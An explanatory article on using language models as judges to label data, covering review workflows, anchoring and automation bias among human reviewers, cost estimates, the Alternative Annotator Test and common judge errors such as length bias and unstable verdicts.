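# Language models as judges for labelling data, and the risk that human reviewers over-rely on them

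## Language models as judges, and the people who check them

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade, classify or compare items, usually pieces of text. It gives each item a label, which can be a category, a score, or a preference for one answer over another. Because these labels cost far less than human ones, search companies, universities and AI developers now collect them in bulk, and many ask a person to check the labels before using them. This reviewer normally sees the judge's label before choosing their own, and experiments show that seeing it first affects their choice.

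### One item, from rubric to dataset

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give a good example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked two language models what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, then asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had not been fine-tuned for conversation, listed three entries that all repeated a phrase about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, the same model after fine-tuning on conversations, wrote short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment.

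The rubric, meaning the instructions for what earns which label, was very simple. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, had to decide which assistant answered better. In its written verdict, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna, describing LLaMA's answer as repetitive and short of clear examples, and Vicuna's as "relevant and accurate".

Suppose a reviewer opens this item, which Zheng and colleagues printed as an illustration. The screen shows the question, both replies, GPT-4's suggested label and its verdict, and the reviewer can accept the label or change it. Vicuna's first example has the economics backwards. It lists higher rates on mortgages, car loans and credit cards as a possible effect of Fed bond purchases, but the purchases raise bond prices, which lowers yields and tends to lower borrowing costs. GPT-4's verdict still describes the reply as accurate, and accepting the label looks sensible because LLaMA's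 list is useless. The reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing the error when reading the two replies alone, but has less reason to look for it after starting with a fluent verdict that names a winner.

Once the reviewer clicks accept, the item becomes a dataset row containing the question, the two replies and the winner. The row doesn't show whether anyone checked the part about interest rates. The preference is probably still right, so the slip does little harm in this project. If the project had asked for an accuracy score for each reply, the same slip would have put a plainly wrong label, approved by a person, into the data.

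Many rubrics use a scale instead. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o grade how relevant web passages were to real search queries, such as "why disability insurance is a smart investment". The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but contains no part of an answer.
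- 2: it contains a partial or complete answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material.
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains a partial or complete answer.

The hard distinction is between scores of 1 and 2. For example, reasonable people will disagree about whether a passage explaining what disability insurance covers partly answers why it is a smart investment. The judge's prompt has the model consider the likely intent of the search, how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, but then output only the score, so a human reviewer has no reasoning to check.

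*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from the research literature how users usually set up a judge. They choose the cases and the criteria, try out models and prompts, run the final version on all the data, and report how well its scores track some reference measure. The answer that counts as correct in such a comparison is called the reference label, or gold label. The reliability of the comparison depends a good deal on whether whoever produced that label had already seen the judge's output.

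### What the labels are for

Judges do two rather different jobs. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates the "LLM-as-evaluator", which scores text that another language model wrote, from the "LLM-as-annotator", which labels text from elsewhere. The bond question is an example of the evaluator's job. A judge that sorts news articles by topic is an annotator. The reviewer faces much the same problem with both jobs.

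The practice got its name in evaluation work. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for using strong models in place of human raters, and credited their own earlier blog post and about ten concurrent or follow-up efforts by others. The same month, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) included GPT-4's grades in a public ranking of chatbots, next to a rating built from 42,000 anonymous human votes. The practice is a little older than the name. Upadhyay and colleagues quote Microsoft researchers as saying that Bing had used language models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline quality measures since late 2022.

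Developers also use judges' output to train models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes its use as feedback during training and in building a reward model, which learns from labelled examples to score outputs and so steers the training of another model. A model trained in either way can learn to repeat the judge's mistakes.

Social scientists use judges to code research texts, work they previously gave to research assistants or to crowd-workers paid by the item. In an early example, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT code tweets and news articles for relevance, stance, topic and framing (*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, March 2023). *LAMUS* (2026) lists content moderation as an established application, along with education, benchmarking and legal reasoning. The label in content moderation is often a yes or no on whether a post is harmful, which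 Chehbouni and colleagues consider a drastic simplification of harm.

Language models are also used for marking. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) covers Estonia's national school-leaving essays, in a design that leaves people responsible for the final decision. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, a language model graded participants' answers against rubrics with sample responses for each score level, and the grades served as the study's outcome data. Students can complain about a wrong mark, but nobody does so for a mislabelled row in a training set.

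### Four arrangements

"Human in the loop" means that a person can change the machine's output before anyone uses it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* follows an earlier survey in sorting set-ups into a single judge, a "jury" of several judges, and a judge with a human in the loop. The last category includes designs with quite different weaknesses. These designs can usefully be distinguished by which items a person sees and whether that person also sees the judge's label on them.

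**The judge alone.** The model's labels go straight into use. This is the cheapest arrangement, but no person checks for errors before the labels enter the dataset. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a further objection from Ian Soboroff of NIST, the US standards institute: if a model writes the answer key, it sets a ceiling on measured performance. A system that does better than the judge loses points wherever the two differ.

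In **full review**, a person looks at every suggested label and accepts or changes it. Researchers who build datasets call this pre-annotation, and search researchers call it post-editing. Most people picture this arrangement when they hear that "a human checks the output", but it is also the one in which the judge's answer can most influence the reviewer's.

Routing keeps the judge's label on some items and sends the rest to people. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) built a system for marking short exam answers that accepts scores when the model's confidence is high, sends uncertain ones to human graders, and uses the teachers' corrections to keep training the model. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) similarly says that uncertain, inconsistent or incomplete cases in maths exams should go to a person. Routing depends on how well the items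 are sorted, because no person checks a mistake the model makes with high confidence.

In an **independent sample**, people label some of the items without seeing the judge's output, and the project compares the two sets of labels. This serves a different purpose from review. Labelling 300 of 30,000 items does not directly improve the labels on the other 29,700, but it gives an estimate of how often the judge is wrong on them and in which direction. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* includes a check of this general type, in which people applied the grading rubrics by hand to a random sample of the responses. Such a sample is independent only if the markers have not seen the model's scores.

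Real projects mix these approaches. Upadhyay and colleagues, for example, ran several versions side by side at TREC 2024, part of the annual search-evaluation exercise that NIST organises. NIST's assessors labelled passages for 27 queries entirely by hand. For another 31 queries, the judge first removed every passage it had graded 0, and the assessors labelled the rest without seeing its grades. For a further 31, the judge again removed its zeros, but the assessors saw the remaining passages sorted by its grade, under a message stating how the language model had rated them. The judge alone labelled passages for all 301 queries.

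The two middle versions both routed passages to assessors by the judge's label rather than its confidence, so the assessors never saw relevant passages that the judge had wrongly graded 0. The versions differed only in whether assessors could see the judge's grades. A project that routes items to people therefore still has to choose whether to show them the judge's answer, and descriptions of "human review" often omit that choice.

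Independent labels also have problems. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* acknowledges that grading before seeing any machine score removes the anchor, but objects that it leaves people to apply a complicated rubric to long answers with no support. Two graders will read the rubric differently, and one grader may revise the criteria while grading, which an earlier study named criteria drift. A reference label is therefore a person's careful judgement, and it can be wrong where the rubric is vague.

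### Anchoring, automation bias and reliance

Four terms describe what can happen between the judge's label and the reviewer's decision. People often use them interchangeably, but the problems they describe have different remedies.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a value they saw first. Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 4 out of 10, but sees a suggested mark of 7 before reading it. She reads the essay properly and still gives it 6. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. A mark suggested by a colleague can cause it as well as one suggested by a machine.

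*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. For example, a moderator sees "not harmful" beside a post and approves it without opening the attached image. The moderator skipped the checking, whereas the anchored teacher did the work but still drifted toward the anchor. A rule that forces people to open the image might therefore help the moderator but not the teacher.

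*Over-reliance* is an outcome in which the reviewer follows the judge on an item where the judge is wrong and the reviewer would have done better alone. For example, a judge wrongly labels a newspaper column's stance on a policy "neutral", and a research assistant who would have chosen "opposed" accepts the label. If the assistant would have chosen "neutral" anyway, the label is just as wrong, but reliance on the judge didn't cause the error.

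*Under-reliance* is the opposite failure, in which the reviewer rejects or ignores a correct label. For example, an examiner might mark down a correct proof that the judge gave full marks, because the method is unfamiliar and the judge misgraded an earlier script.

Over-reliance is hard to measure because it depends on what the reviewer would have done alone. Two simpler measures need only a reference label. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggested labels that a reviewer accepts, and the overcorrection rate is the share of correct suggested labels that a reviewer changes. These terms follow the vocabulary of *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes overlooked mistakes from unnecessary changes.

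Most of this vocabulary is decades older than language models. The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, especially by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Automation Bias*, first published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, studied pilots flying simulated scenarios and defined the bias as errors that arise when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, separates omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, where they follow the aid's directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley had already written about automation in general, calling over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) illustrate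 misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system failed and then ran aground, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

How often reviewers agree with the judge mostly doesn't measure the judge's accuracy if they saw its labels first, though projects often report agreement as if it did.

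Take labels with two options, such as harmful or not harmful. Let *p* be the share of the judge's labels that are correct, *u* the undercorrection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. The reviewer agrees with the judge on the correct labels left alone plus the wrong labels let through:

agreement = *p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*u*

The final dataset is right on the correct labels left alone plus the wrong labels that the reviewer fixed:

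accuracy = *p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)

A higher undercorrection rate raises the reviewer's agreement with the judge and lowers the accuracy of the final labels. Suppose the judge labels 80 of 100 items correctly and the reviewer never changes a correct label. A reviewer who corrects all 20 mistakes agrees with the judge 80% of the time and produces a dataset that is 100% accurate. One who corrects 10 ends up with 90% agreement and 90% accuracy. One who approves everything unread has 100% agreement and 80% accuracy. A project manager who sees only the agreement figure cannot tell this last reviewer from a diligent one checking a judge that made no mistakes.

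Agreement means more when the person labelled the items without seeing the judge's labels. Suppose a judge and a person are each right on 80% of two-option items, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on only 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which looks less impressive in a report. But where they agree, the shared label is right about 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68), compared with 80% for the labels of the reviewer who approved everything. The 94% is optimistic because people and models can make the same mistakes. For example, both may miss that a well-written paragraph has the interest rates backwards.

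Adding a second reviewer does not fix the problem if both see the same suggestions. Beck and colleagues note that studies reporting high-quality data from pre-annotation have often measured quality by agreement between annotators, which can overstate it when the same suggestions influenced them all. Survey researchers had long before found a similar problem when checking the codes that a first coder had assigned to people's free-text answers. They call it dependent verification when the checker can see the first code. Beck and colleagues draw a plausible explanation from that field: checkers save themselves effort, use rules of thumb, defer to sources they like or think competent, and assume that the codes follow some logic even when they are mistakes.

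## How a judge produces labels and what it saves

### From rubric to label

A good rubric settles awkward cases in advance. In *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 extract greenhouse gas figures from 139 company reports and wrote strict rules for the people who checked them. A figure counted only if it covered the whole company, followed the standard division of emissions into "scopes" (direct, from purchased energy, and from the rest of the supply chain), gave an absolute amount, and was a total rather than a subcategory. For example, a 2% cut at the company's South Asian plants fails all four tests. About half of the reports contained no valid figure, partly because the rules were so strict.

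Rubrics for longer texts often turn several criteria into one number. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, describe two ways of doing this on Meta's internal labelling platform, where the judge mostly grades the work of human annotators. The first starts from a maximum score *M* and subtracts a penalty *e* for each type of error, multiplied by the number *m* of times it occurs:

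score = *M* − (*e*₁*m*₁ + *e*₂*m*₂ + …)

The second gives each criterion a weight *w* and adds up the grades *g*, each as a fraction of the top grade *G*:

score = *w*₁(*g*₁/*G*₁) + *w*₂(*g*₂/*G*₂) + …

In one example, helpfulness and truthfulness each carry 30% of the weight and harmlessness carries 40%. An answer graded 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, 2 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness scores 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.40, or 70%. More than half of that score comes from harmlessness, so an answer with a low truthfulness grade could still pass a 65% threshold. If truthfulness matters most in a project, its grade should be kept separate.

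The prompt contains the rubric, the item and an instruction about the form of the reply. The judge can either score one item or choose between two. When choosing, it doesn't have to apply a scale consistently across thousands of items, but the number of calls grows quickly. Ranking ten chatbots on one question takes 10 scores or 45 comparisons.

Prompts also differ in how much help they contain. A zero-shot prompt has only instructions, a few-shot prompt adds a handful of labelled examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to reason step by step before answering. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that four examples improved nearly every judge tested, while step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases. The examples helped partly by showing how people use the scale. When people rated the consistency of machine-written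 summaries, they gave the top score 89% of the time, but most of the models gave it only about 30% of the time until they were given examples. These results may already be out of date. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that, with newer models, zero-shot prompts did slightly better than few-shot or chain-of-thought prompts, and a majority vote over all three did best.

The model's reply is text, so a program has to find the label in it. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues used regular expressions, which are search patterns, to turn GPT-4's replies into rows with a value for each year, scope and page. This step can introduce simple errors. For example, if a judge replies "between 2 and 3", a pattern that takes the first digit will record a 2. Dropping replies the program can't parse is also risky, because they probably come from the harder items.

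Some errors happen before the model writes anything. In the emissions project, search software picked the three pages of each report that best matched a question about CO₂. GPT-4 received only those and the neighbouring pages, so it could not extract figures from anywhere else in the report. It also missed some figures, which the annotators had to add by hand. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects the rows on the screen would not find these missing figures.

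Many projects call the judge more than once. They may run the same prompt five times and keep the majority label, or run a comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues suggested declaring a winner only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise. Repetition removes some random variation, but it multiplies the cost and doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

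Finally, people label a sample, which should exclude any items used to tune the prompt, and the project compares the judge's labels with theirs. The result is usually a single accuracy figure measured against the annotators' majority vote. This figure is hard to interpret because individual people also disagree with the majority, so 80% might be poor on an easy task and better than most people manage on a hard one. An average can also hide wide variation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

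### An illustrative budget

The prices in this example are made up, but they make it easy to see where the money goes. The total cost of labelling *N* items is roughly

cost = *F* + *N*(*j* + *f* × *k* × *h*)

where *j* is the judge's price per item, *f* the share of items that people look at, *k* the number of people who look at each of those, and *h* what each of them costs per item. *F* is the fixed cost of setting up: writing the rubric, tuning the prompt and labelling a test sample. Take 10,000 items and ignore *F* for the moment.

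| Arrangement | Judge | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people label every item at $0.50 each | – | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Judge alone at $0.01 per item | $100 | – | $100 |
| Judge, then one $0.30 review of every item | $100 | $3,000 | $3,100 |
| Judge, then three people at $0.50 each on a routed 15% | $100 | $2,250 | $2,350 |

Paying people accounts for about 97% of the cost with full review and 96% with routing. Halving the judge's price would save $50, while routing 10% of items instead of 15% would save $750. Routing is cheaper than full review here only if fewer than 20% of items go to people. At 20%, getting three labels at $0.50 each for every routed item costs as much as reviewing all the items at $0.30 each.

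The $0.30 cost of a review is the least certain number in the table. It is based on the assumption that checking a label takes less time than choosing one from scratch, but *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which annotators did not work faster when they saw a model's labels. If a review costs $0.50, full review comes to $5,100.

The fixed cost of testing the judge matters most when the judge works alone. Testing it on 100 items with three human labels each would cost $150, more than running the judge on all 10,000 items. But that is only 1% of the cost of having three people label every item, so cost is a poor reason to skip the test.

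### What researchers have actually paid

In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's labels cost under $0.003 each, about twenty times cheaper than those of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. That price still appears in later work such as *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025). The gap can now be much wider. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, human labels for 5,000 items cost $416, or 8.3 cents per item. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, nearly eighty times cheaper.

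Using an expensive model can remove much of the saving. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41, or roughly $0.55, for three crowd labels on an example. It estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a model that researchers host themselves, but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Both estimates assume about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) gives an even wider range, from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction, so 10,000 predictions could cost anywhere from 20 cents to $2,800 depending on the model. At $0.36 an item, the judge in the illustrative budget would cost $3,600, more than the human review of its labels, which is the larger expense only when the judge is cheap.

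The price of human labels also depends on how many answers are discarded. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 examples, but discarded so many workers' answers that 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students, at $68.75 per 100, were cheaper by that measure. The paper also notes that methodological work tends to count only a model's API fee, the provider's charge for using it, as the cost of its labels.

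Some published cost comparisons need checking. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) compares A$87,500 for human labels on about 42,000 lines of lyrics with less than A$75 in API fees. But at the stated speed of 120 lines an hour and pay of A$25 an hour, labelling each line once costs A$8,750. A total of A$87,500 therefore implies ten labels per line, although the paper describes three annotators per song. Three labels per line would cost A$26,250, which is still more than 350 times the API fees. With fewer than 1,000 lines, according to the paper, setting up its hybrid system may take more time than it saves.

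Models are also fast. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 labelled 1,000 samples in 71 minutes for less than three cents. At that speed, 10,000 samples take about half a day without parallel calls.

Savings are much smaller when people stay in the workflow. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), models reduced the human labour of moderating short videos by 27%, 52% and 85% on three issues. Running a commercial model on a video cost 34% to 51% as much as a human label, compared with about 7% for a model on the project's own machines. If the commercial model had processed every video, its fee would have exceeded the 27% saving on the first issue. Combining people with locally run models cut total costs by 25% to 79%.

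Jacob Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), includes two projects that show different ways to spare experts, who are usually the most expensive annotators. The first, *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows* (Beck, Kemeter and colleagues, 2025), compared a domain expert's land-use labels with those of 15 other annotators, some human and some automated. The researchers then simulated a workflow that kept the automated label when its certainty score was high and sent the other images to people. This cut total costs by more than half with little loss of quality. The dissertation reports that the need for experts fell especially when the workflow used the model's self-reported uncertainty. The later discussion of routing considers how far such reports can be trusted. The workflow was also simulated on labels the researchers already had, which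 is easier than running a live project.

The second is the emissions project, which used agreement between people instead of the model's uncertainty. Two trained non-experts independently checked GPT-4's figures for each report. If they agreed on everything and neither asked for help, the project accepted the report, as happened with 83 of the 139 reports. The other 56 went to two pairs of experts, who agreed on 28 and settled the remaining 28 in a meeting. So about 60% of the reports took no expert time in the main review.

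The design is sensible, but if both non-experts accept the same wrong number from GPT-4, the report never reaches the experts. Both non-experts saw GPT-4's answer, and Beck, Steinberg and colleagues say it is unclear how far this led people to confirm it. The experts sided with one of the non-experts in 97% of cases, but this is weak evidence about the reports they never saw. Sending a random ten or twenty of the 83 to experts who had not seen GPT-4's figures would have given at least a rough idea of how many errors got through. The paper advises users who are in doubt to use only the reports that experts reviewed.

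### The Alternative Annotator Test

Cheap labels are only useful if they are good enough, and an accuracy score doesn't establish how good they need to be. Calderon and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test to give a yes or no answer on whether a judge's labels are good enough, and they recommend using 50 to 100 test items. The test compares the judge with each of at least three people.

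Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the stance of the same 100 news articles, and so does the judge. The test first leaves Ana out and treats Ben's and Chloe's labels as the standard. For each article, it compares the share of them who agree with the judge to the share who agree with Ana. If Ben, Chloe and the judge all chose "opposed" but Ana chose "neutral", the judge does better on that article. (For numerical scores, the test uses the distance from the other people's scores.)

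Suppose the judge does better than Ana on 12 of 100 articles, Ana does better on 18, and they tie on the other 70. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Ana on 82% of articles, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 88%. Calderon and colleagues call these figures advantage probabilities and write them as ρ.

Next comes the cost allowance, ε. Because the judge is cheaper, it may fall somewhat short of Ana and still win. The condition is

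ρ(judge) > ρ(Ana) − ε

and the judge has to meet it by more than chance would easily explain, which a t-test checks. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 against experts. If Ana is a crowd worker, the judge has to beat 0.78. Its 0.82 is higher, but with only 100 articles the margin could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.23), so it doesn't win. If Ana is an expert, the bar drops to 0.68 and the judge wins comfortably (p ≈ 0.006) with exactly the same labels.

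The test then repeats this with Ben left out, and again with Chloe left out. It corrects for running several related tests, then counts the wins. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means two out of three.

The judge could still beat Ana even though it was worse than her more often than it was better. A judge that passes is acceptable at the chosen allowance, ε, but may be a slightly worse annotator than the people it replaces. The result therefore depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with ε below 0.05. Anyone who picks ε after seeing the results can more or less decide whether the judge passes.

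With their recommended values and the right prompt, at least one of their six models passed on nine of ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues used to introduce LLM judges. Results also varied within tasks. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when labelling colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so each criterion needs its own test.

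A practical drawback is that the same people have to label all the test items, and crowd work is often not organised that way. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected did not meet this requirement, and their AltRA-Test drops it. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how agreement changes. The judge passes if the evidence shows that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must rise by less than 0.04, so agreement must stay above 0.56.

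Omar and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge used its best prompt, although trying up to five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Results varied widely by dataset. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about loneliness.

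There is some evidence that judges that pass the test also label accurately. One of the datasets consists of small photographs of objects whose true labels are known, and people label 94% of them correctly on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is reassuring, but people seldom make the same mistake about whether a photo shows a cat or a truck. On other tasks, people and the model may well make the same mistakes, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect such errors.

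Either test can justify using a particular model and prompt in place of another annotator of the same kind, on similar items, but neither shows that any single label is correct. Passing is also weak evidence if the annotators were poor, since a weak panel is easier to match. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass the AltRA-Test once agreement among people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The human labels also have to come from people who have not seen the judge's output, or anchoring on that output will improve the judge's result. Kim prefers to keep a sample of human ratings in the final analysis even after the judge has passed, and calculates that the judge's accuracy in predicting those ratings limits how many it can replace.

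A judge can also pass overall while representing one group badly. In one dataset, annotators from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, rated the safety of a chatbot's conversations. Four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled everyone's ratings, but three of the four failed among Latinx annotators when each group was tested separately.

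## Where judges go wrong

### Random and systematic error

A judge may give the same item a different label the second time. This random error arises largely because language models choose each word partly by chance. Systematic error is a mistake the judge repeats on every similar item, such as giving long essays higher marks than they deserve.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often verdicts change by having two older OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Roughly three in ten pairs got the same verdict every time, but for a similar share, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary items would probably change less often. Yagubyan also shuffled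 the order of the answers between runs, so some of the changes may reflect a systematic preference for whichever answer came first.

In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority over all 50 runs 95% of the time, though the 50-run majority can be wrong.

For numerical scores, a short formula shows how far repetition helps. Suppose a judge's scores are off by *b* on average and vary around their own average with a standard deviation of *s*. If a project averages *n* independent runs, the expected squared error is

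*b*² + *s*²/*n*

If an essay deserves 75 and a judge's marks for it average 70, with a standard deviation of 3, a single run is typically about 5.8 marks off. Averaging nine runs reduces the typical error to 5.1, and no number of runs will bring it below 5.

Systematic error is also harder to notice. Running the judge twice on the same item can reveal random error, but systematic error repeats and looks like reliability. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading models on student essays. Each model gave an essay the same or a similar mark each time, and the models' marks were much closer to each other's than to the human examiners'. Without human marks for comparison, a university would have found both results reassuring.

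### Accuracy depends on the task

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports one of the best marking results of 2026. It compared Claude Opus 4.6's marks with the course instructor's on 20 handwritten papers from a computer graphics exam in Saudi Arabia, which students answered in a mix of Arabic and English. The totals had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. Most of that difference was due to leniency, as the model gave an average of 0.68 marks more than the instructor.

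Agreement varied widely between questions, which the totals don't show. The model's mark matched the instructor's on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but only 11 of 20 drawings. Agreement was also poor on two questions about refresh rates and frame rates, which asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice. The model tended to give marks for correct definitions that didn't address the advice.

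The only human marker, AlGhamdi, marked the papers blind, but then compared the two sets of marks and revised some before calculating the results. AlGhamdi raised eight human marks to match the model's and overrode seven of the model's marks. These are small numbers in a sample of 440 marks, but they make the published agreement slightly higher than it would have been in the blind comparison.

The Cambridge-led team got much weaker results on essays. It collected 761 psychology essays from three universities and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them out of 100. The models' marks fell in the same degree class as the examiners', out of five classes, for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan, or about 44% overall.

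The models gave middling marks to nearly everything. On average, they marked essays that examiners had given 75 several marks lower, and essays given 50 several marks higher. This may explain much of the gap between the universities. Cambridge's marks covered the narrowest range, and a judge that favours middling marks will often be right when most essays deserve them. The 63% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models can tell a good essay from a mediocre one.

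Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested models as markers on different types of physics work. For 1,151 school and textbook questions, they averaged the marks of five models and measured the error as a fraction of the marks available. The error was 0.127 when the models had only the question and the answer, and 0.083 when they also had the correct solution. The human markers' error, measured against their majority, was 0.051.

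The researchers then supplied false solutions, for example with a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. The error rose to 0.316, far worse than with no solution. In many cases the models gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from the false solution. This was partly because the prompt told them to compare each answer with the solution supplied and to be strict. But a physics teacher with the same instructions would probably notice some of the impossible solutions. A mistake in an answer key can therefore cause systematic marking errors on every script.

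Yeadon and colleagues found that a low average error can be misleading when models mark physics essays. Without examples, individual models were off by about 10 to 25 marks out of 100. Adding a marking guide and marked sample essays reduced the errors to between 3 and 6 marks, but the models' ranking of the essays still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The models had matched the usual range of marks without identifying which essays deserved the higher ones. The human markers barely agreed on a ranking either, with an average correlation of 0.05 between pairs of markers, so comparison with the human ranking could hardly have shown that a judge was good.

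Judges have also done poorly at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so the exact ranking of the models means little. Still, these results give no sign that newer models do better at this task.

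### Surface features

Judges often favour the answer that looks better, even when it is worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a benchmark called LLMBar. Part of LLMBar contains pairs written so that the more attractive answer is the worse one. On these pairs, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On an easier part, the median judge was right 89% of the time.

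Mukherjee and Sitaram measured the 45.6% accuracy after scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the results, a standard remedy for position bias. Without this remedy, accuracy was slightly higher, at 48.3%, because position bias had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers.

The models contained better information than their verdicts reflected. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from a judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the answers. The probe was right 84.6% of the time. It succeeded partly by learning that short answers tend to win on this benchmark, but it was still right 68.6% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. A project can use this method only if it has human labels to train the probe and access to the model's activations, which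 providers of commercial judges generally don't offer.

LLMBar is designed to mislead judges, but in ordinary data the better-looking answer is often better. A judge that relies on appearance can therefore be right about most items, which makes the shortcut hard to detect. It starts to fail when appearance is no longer a good guide to quality, for instance when students discover that longer essays get higher marks. The Cambridge-led team found that all three of its models gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, which often had little to do with academic quality.

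### Earlier scores in the prompt

Many systems send a text back for revision and then ask a judge to score it again, sometimes with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this matters. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three versions of the prompt:

- The first contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
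- The second added that the text was a revision.
- The third also included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

They ran each combination 100 times at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. This makes 192,000 evaluations.

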